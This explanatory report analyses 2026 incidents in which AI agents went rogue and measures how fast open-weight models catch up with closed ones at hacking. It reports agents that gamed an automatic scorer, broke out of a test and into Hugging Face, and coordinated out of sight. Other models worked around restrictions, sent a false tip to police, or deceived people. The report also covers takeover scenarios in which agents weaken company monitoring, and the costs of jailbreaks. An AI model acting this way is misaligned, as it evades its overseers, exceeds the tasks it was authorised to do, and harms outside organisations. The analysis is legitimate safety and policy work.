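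The attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for wanting the industry to slow down. He thinks a swarm of more capable agents with the same tendency to misbehave could have caused catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

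Cotra, giving a personal view after the investigation, was even more alarmed. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Her six-month estimate applies only to the hidden operation, not to these later steps or to a takeover.

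Both forecasts are judgements, and nobody can measure "half the distance" to a takeover. Amodei's forecast also assumes that agents become more capable without becoming better behaved, although OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. But Cotra thinks a later swarm could hide much better, so there may never be another warning this clear.

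### How far ahead the model was

The agents copied some private data and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The attack is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents for days, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because these agents were only trying to pass a test.

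The main model may not have been far ahead of its rivals, either. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of similar scale can differ in skill, and OpenAI had trained this one to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. But copies of Sol also took part in the attack, and one repeated an important part of the break-in. Sol's 5 per cent share would show that it was less inclined to attack only if OpenAI had launched similar numbers of both models.

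OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If open models are six months behind, then by about January 2027 anyone could run a model as capable as the July one without monitoring.

A follower's open model also helped the victim. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial services, but the services' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This got even more attention than the attack itself, according to Fortune (2026).

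A closed model might also have done the job with its filters off. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI switched them off. Companies could offer this to trusted defenders in general, but a victim in the middle of an attack cannot wait for permission. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready beforehand, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

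### Capability, missing safeguards or poor practice

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could cut a model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, and it had improved the monitoring by studying this attack.

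Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when there are so many agents. If the reduction had applied to each of the 700 attackers separately, about seven would still have attacked. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, because the 700 relied heavily on one another's discoveries. But a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's practice was poor as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who repaired the system during the July outage did not realise that agents were communicating through it, although another team had seen this happen in May. The attack might never have happened if the staff on call on 27 June had stopped the test and found out what was happening. OpenAI also discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded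 the model for similar cheating, which became more common as training went on.

But a much weaker model, with the same safeguards missing and the same managers, would not have escaped the test environment, because getting out required finding flaws that nobody knew about. So capability made the attack possible, and better safeguards or a more careful response could probably have stopped it. That fits the position that a developer's conduct matters more than its place in the race, though the necessary standard of conduct keeps rising. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

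OpenAI had a sensible reason for switching safeguards off, since it wanted to find out the most its models could do. A follower that never runs such tests avoids this kind of accident but releases its model without knowing what the model can do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it all the time in the conditions that OpenAI created for a test. But most of these users lack OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI ran enormous numbers of agents, some for days, and found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message exchange.

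### Further incidents at the leading companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found that three models had compromised the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One was a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. In September, the company raised the number of cases to four after searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

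In these cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything. This looks more like an equipment accident than a loss of control, though the organisations were still attacked.

Under a new disclosure policy, OpenAI published six more incidents involving its own agents in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October. It rated two of these "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June, one of its agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not hear about it until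 September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In October, Anthropic further disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, one of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest kind of Claude, and was far from the frontier by then. A model evidently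 doesn't have to be at the frontier to ignore limits, though it may have to be for serious hacking.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests because it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This supports the worry that newer models can be more capable and also behave worse. It also shows a leading developer finding a problem and holding a model back. A follower that did less testing might have released an equivalent model.

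Developers can use a model internally without releasing it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for programming and producing data. Anthropic said it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

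By November the gap seemed to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. The sources are unnamed and their opinions are no substitute for test results, but they are among the few people who have used the models. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so keeping such models internal would not solve the problem.

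Secret models also make the lag look shorter than it is. If a leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it six months after the release is nine months behind.

### Who finds and reports incidents

Nearly all of these reports come from the leading companies, and most followers publish nothing similar. A simple count of published incidents would therefore make the leaders look more dangerous even if they were not. Suppose a leader and a follower each have 20 incidents a year. The leader finds 90 per cent of them and publishes all 18. The follower finds a quarter of its incidents and publishes one in ten of those. That averages half an incident a year, so in many years the follower would appear to have had none.

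It is doubtful that a follower would have noticed an attack like the one in July. OpenAI has far more money for security than most of its rivals, yet *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stressed that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into another company. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Hugging Face's records contained a trace of one of OpenAI's systems, so it might eventually have identified the source. It would have been less likely to identify the source of an attack from someone's private copy of an open model.

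However, Meta, one of the followers, has also reported that a model got out during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The other followers' silence is not evidence that they have had as many incidents as OpenAI. Most have less computing power, so they probably run fewer agents for less time.

Companies that report incidents also attract criticism that silent ones avoid. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions.

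Evidence from outside the companies is less exposed to this bias. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its hacking tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. That count does not cover followers' models. Transluce, an independent research group, searched the open web for traces of agents. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce found a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also found agents misusing other federal and state websites. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI, so part of it may have come from another developer's agents or from an open model run privately.

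## How fast open models such as GLM-5.2 follow the leaders in hacking ability

British and American government testers have tried to measure how long open models take to match the leaders at hacking. Anthropic tried to use that delay three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at hacking. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities* (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also exploit them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the model chained several flaws together, wrote an attack on a web browser and developed a way to run code on a remote computer.

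Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It committed $100 million of free use to this programme, called Project Glasswing. Many of the partners it added later maintain code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

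Glasswing gave defenders a head start before other developers had a comparable model. How much this helped them depends on what Mythos Preview could do that older models could not. An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the two skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

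Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview's score was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was two or three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can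 recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has found it.

If older models could already find most of these flaws, so could attackers, and Glasswing was partly fixing flaws that were exposed before Mythos existed. The partners were still ahead in writing exploits, which helps defenders confirm that a suspected flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's attack testing in under three weeks.

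### The lag in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 needed some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 would normally need a person with at least ten years' experience.

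AISI also tested the models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about five months behind. On the simulated company, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

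AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks. The step count doesn't show why a model got stuck. A model that stops at step 11 may lack the skill to exploit the next computer, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders watching them. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

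The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek. Repeated runs help if a model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always fails at the same step. DeepSeek's model did worse on this network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new.

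AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, which predated the April release of Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 against the newest American models

The American assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how large that jump was. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each exploit earns up to 16 points, on a scale that runs from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two closed models already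 on general sale, each earned about 40 per cent.

Yet CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Both findings can be true, because a lag measures how long ago a leader had the follower's present ability. The follower could take much longer than that to reach the leader's present ability if the leader has just jumped ahead.

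To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all abilities and difficulties together from the results, then looks for an earlier model with the same ability. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent.

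Two weeks after this assessment, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and still well behind the leaders:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
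| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that the model used to run any code it liked, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the American average at 76.2 per cent and suggests in a headline that distillation may explain the gap. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher here than the 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment, so differences of two or three points on this test mean little.

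The gap in percentage points had widened. The best open model's score had risen from the low twenties to 32 per cent, while the leaders' had risen from 57 per cent, scored by Mythos Preview, to an average of 76. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten runs, which GLM-5.2 had not managed. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a reliable model, because 22 independent attempts with a one-in-ten chance each give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulated company raised no alarms, but a real one might notice the early failures.

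*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, similarly found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models. GLM-5.2 had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. In open-ended research on real software, however, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified success.

### An open model level with Mythos 5

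In October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in June.

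*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's tests on three new networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The first network was a small company with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine, and the models started inside it. Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In the second, the models had to break in from outside through a vulnerable website. Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, though their average performance was comparable. The third network had no deliberate weakness, and both models failed in all twelve attempts.

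The samples are small: three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so Kimi may be somewhat better or worse than Mythos 5. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 on average for each success on the first network and $420 on the second. Again, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI did not measure exploit writing, the skill in which Mythos Preview had stood out most.

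Mythos Preview's lead on this kind of task therefore lasted about seven months, from its announcement in April to the release of Kimi's weights in November. AISI did not compare Kimi with Mythos Preview directly, but Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 probably matches Mythos Preview too.

Epoch's estimate also allows a rough check on whether the follower repeated the jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, the leaders would otherwise have reached its level in about November 2026. An open model 4 to 7 months behind that trend would have reached it between March and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it by October 2026, so it seems to have repeated the leaders' jump rather than followed the old trend. The check is only suggestive because Epoch's index mostly measures exploit writing. Also, if Mythos Preview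 was just three months ahead, the low end of Epoch's range, the old trend would have brought an open model to its level as early as November 2026.

There is less evidence on exploit writing. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its August model, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model came behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own comparison on ExploitBench. If independent testers confirmed this result, it would mean that the ability to write exploits has spread even faster than the ability to attack whole networks.

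By December the leaders had improved again, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into AISI's third network in every run they completed, Faisal reports. AISI expects open models to reach that level during 2027. A company whose security depends on having no known weaknesses is therefore still safe from open models, but perhaps for less than a year.

Followers have also begun to allow a short time for preparation before they release a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done on a larger scale. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights, and left about as long for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 during those 11 days. That is enough time to warn people about a model, but too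 little to repair much of the software it could attack.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
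| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

These estimates agree fairly well and fit the general gap of four to eight months that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives, using other people's data. But a single benchmark can suggest almost any lag. On a test of school mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5 per cent. Nobody could work out a lag from those scores, because both are close to the maximum.

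The same problem affects CyberGym, a hacking benchmark that companies often quote, which asks models to trigger known flaws. Epoch thinks that models can score little higher on it, partly because some of its instructions are too vague for even a perfect model to follow. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent, but this may not mean that an open model is ahead of the frontier.

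Followers often do worse on private tests. CAISI wrote one called PortBench, in which models translate working programs from one programming language into another. GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but only 6 points below it on a well-known public programming test. It also did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, the four-month-old model it had equalled at hacking. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers may train with well-known benchmarks in mind. But PortBench also tests a different kind of work from the public test, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference.

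Leading models do not always do better on private tests, though. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested models on 100 private web applications without showing them the source code. Claude Opus 5 broke 22 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke 21, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each broke 12. With 100 applications, a difference of several could easily be due to chance, and closed models may have lost points by refusing to attack.

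GLM-5.2 may have been only two months behind Mythos at finding flaws. Tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal found the two roughly comparable at targeted searches for vulnerabilities, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. This is consistent with Epoch's doubts about how far ahead Mythos ever was in this skill. But targeted searches are easier than searching an entire operating system, so the result does not mean that GLM-5.2 could have done all the work of Glasswing.

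The estimated lead also depends on which dates are used. AISI's estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro runs from the release of Mythos 5 to the day Moonshot first offered its model as a service. The lead grows to nearly five months if it is counted to the publication of the weights, and to seven if it is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already been using privately for some weeks. Anthropic did not release a model of this class outside Glasswing during the first two of those months, so other defenders could not use that part of the lead.

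### What open and closed models refuse to do

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to contradict each other. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that the model refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests.

In one CAISI test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. In another, it never refused during 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real exploits over as many as 300 messages but mention no victim or bad intention. SaferAI's result resembles that of the second test. The model's refusals evidently depend more on how a request is worded than on the harm the work could do.

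Such a model may refuse to help a beginner who announces a plan to attack a hospital, but it will help a competent criminal who asks for the same work in neutral terms. It is hard to do much better with refusals alone, because security professionals also write exploits and their requests look the same. Customer checks and monitoring around a closed model can help distinguish these professionals from criminals.

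Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. Before releasing it, Moonshot said that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but the model could still attack a company network as well as Mythos 5. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for harmful help, though its refusals were easy to defeat. Yet it refused none of AISI's network attacks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it.

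Struppek and colleagues work for FAR.AI, which had found its jailbreaks of xAI's and Google's closed models in a July test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For that test, FAR.AI built a tool that automatically combined known tricks into new attacks, and calculated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

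| Closed model | Developer | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |

All four models were closed, so openness cannot explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. Being a leading developer does not explain it either, since Google is one and its model was among the weak ones. FAR.AI says that other developers were already using defences against every weakness it found, so xAI and Google could have had better safeguards. This supports the view that a developer's conduct matters more than whether it leads or follows.

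Even $14,000 is not much money for a government or a successful ransomware gang. The estimate is also for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

As long as an attacker could break Grok 4.5's safeguards for $24, strict safeguards on an open model of similar ability would have protected few people, because attackers could have used Grok instead. Strict safeguards on Grok would also have protected few people while attackers could use such an open model. It is therefore hard to blame either group of developers alone for the help available to attackers at a given time. But xAI can fix Grok later, while Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.2.

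### What attackers have used so far

One of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks used a closed leading model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude's safeguards failed because the hackers pretended to be testing their clients' defences, which made the work look legitimate. GLM-5.2's safeguards failed in much the same way in CAISI's second test.

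Claude sometimes gave the hackers passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded money from them.

Attackers have used open models as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported on malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for searching a victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. The model was far behind the best models of the time, but the commands were simple enough that the attackers didn't need a better one.

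In these examples, the closed model did much more of the attack. That was to be expected in 2025, when open models lagged by 6 to 10 months, by AISI's measurement, and were less able to carry out a long attack alone. A hacker who wanted the most capable help had to risk Anthropic noticing.

Attacks made with open models can also be harder to identify, which distorts the public record. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the hackers' requests passed through its own service. The Ukrainian investigators could identify Qwen because the malicious software sent its requests to a hosting service run by Hugging Face. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own computers, the victims would have seen the commands but perhaps never learned that an AI had written them. If developers caught one in five attacks made with closed models, and investigators identified the model in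 one in fifty attacks made with open ones, the public record would contain ten closed cases for every open one even if attackers used both equally.

Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can confidently correct the count. FAR.AI notes that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop exploits, but does not divide these cases between open and closed models. A shortage of known attacks with open models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, but somewhat better evidence that none has yet caused a disaster, since the victims of a very large attack would notice it whichever model the attackers used.

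The cases from 2025 are also a poor guide to the period after November 2026, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. Hackers now have less reason to use closed models, which are monitored and usually cost more. Security researchers were already worried about the falling cost of hacking when GLM-5.2 appeared in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

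Size still limits who can run these models in complete privacy. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A state or a rich criminal group can buy or rent enough machines. Many others will use the model through a hosting company, which can, if it chooses, monitor their requests and close their accounts.

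## How far followers depend on copying the leaders

If Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro its hacking ability by copying American models, the danger from that model is a delayed effect of the leaders' progress. But if Moonshot would have developed that ability without copying, the danger would remain even if the American companies stopped advancing. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of copying on an industrial scale, but it is much clearer that they copy than how much copying helps them.

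### Why abilities spread even without copying

A follower can reach a capability later than the leaders without copying anyone, simply because it has less money and has to wait for training to get cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model this by writing a system's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money a developer spends on training. The function *f*ₕ converts that money into computation at current chip prices, and *f*ₐ converts the computation into performance using current methods.

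As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less every year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same improvements also raise the performance that a fixed budget can buy, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones, and move on to something more advanced while the others catch up. But a small developer could sometimes be first, because some specialised systems need much less computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model of the same year.

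The speed of this process depends on how fast costs fall, and the paper's figures predate 2023. The computation needed to recognise images with a given accuracy was halving every nine months, and the computation a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years. Together these trends halved the cost of a given level of performance roughly every six and a half months. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, trained in 2020, for a tenth of the price, which implies a similar rate for language models.

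If a dangerous ability first appears in a system that costs $1 billion to train, that rate gives these results:

| Months later | Cost of the same ability | Cost, at the original prices, of what $1 billion now buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 22 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 43 | $10 million | $100 billion |
| 65 | $1 million | $1 trillion |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 22 months behind, or 11 months if costs now fall twice as fast. The leader can widen the gap by spending more each year, as the largest companies have done.

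Followers in this model catch up without copying, so a follower's late arrival does not show that it copied. The length of the delay is slightly better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. At the older rate, a tenfold gap should have put Chinese models about 22 months behind. By Epoch AI's measure, however, they have trailed American models by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Cheaper training alone would explain a seven-month delay only if costs halved about every two months. The comparison is rough, because companies spend most of their computing budgets on things other than final training runs, but it suggests that followers have some help beyond cheaper training.

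### How distillation works

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from a collection that includes much of the public internet. In *post-training*, developers refine it, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts difficult problems and developers reward successful attempts.

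*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a developer can use a rival's model, called the teacher, to train its own. The developer can prompt the teacher to write new problems and solutions, or use deceptive prompts to extract the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which American companies usually hide. It can also use the teacher to remove errors from data it already owns, or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

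Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported a small case of such copying in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and similar projects, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

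Copying is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments and failed attempts behind a model that can solve the problem. The copier pays for the answer and can reuse it as often as it likes. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A company short of chips also saves its own computing power, because the rival's data centres generate the answers.

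The student does not get everything, however. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions. A student model with 32 billion weights, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at any one time, scored 62.1 per cent. One with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that copied answers mostly give a model its starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. In that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. A copier therefore still needs a lot of chips and the skill to use them.

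### Accusations of industrial-scale copying

In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Much larger numbers followed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

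| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Over one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training. Anyone who tests a Chinese model through its developer's service could therefore be measuring Claude instead,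 which is a good reason to test the published weights.

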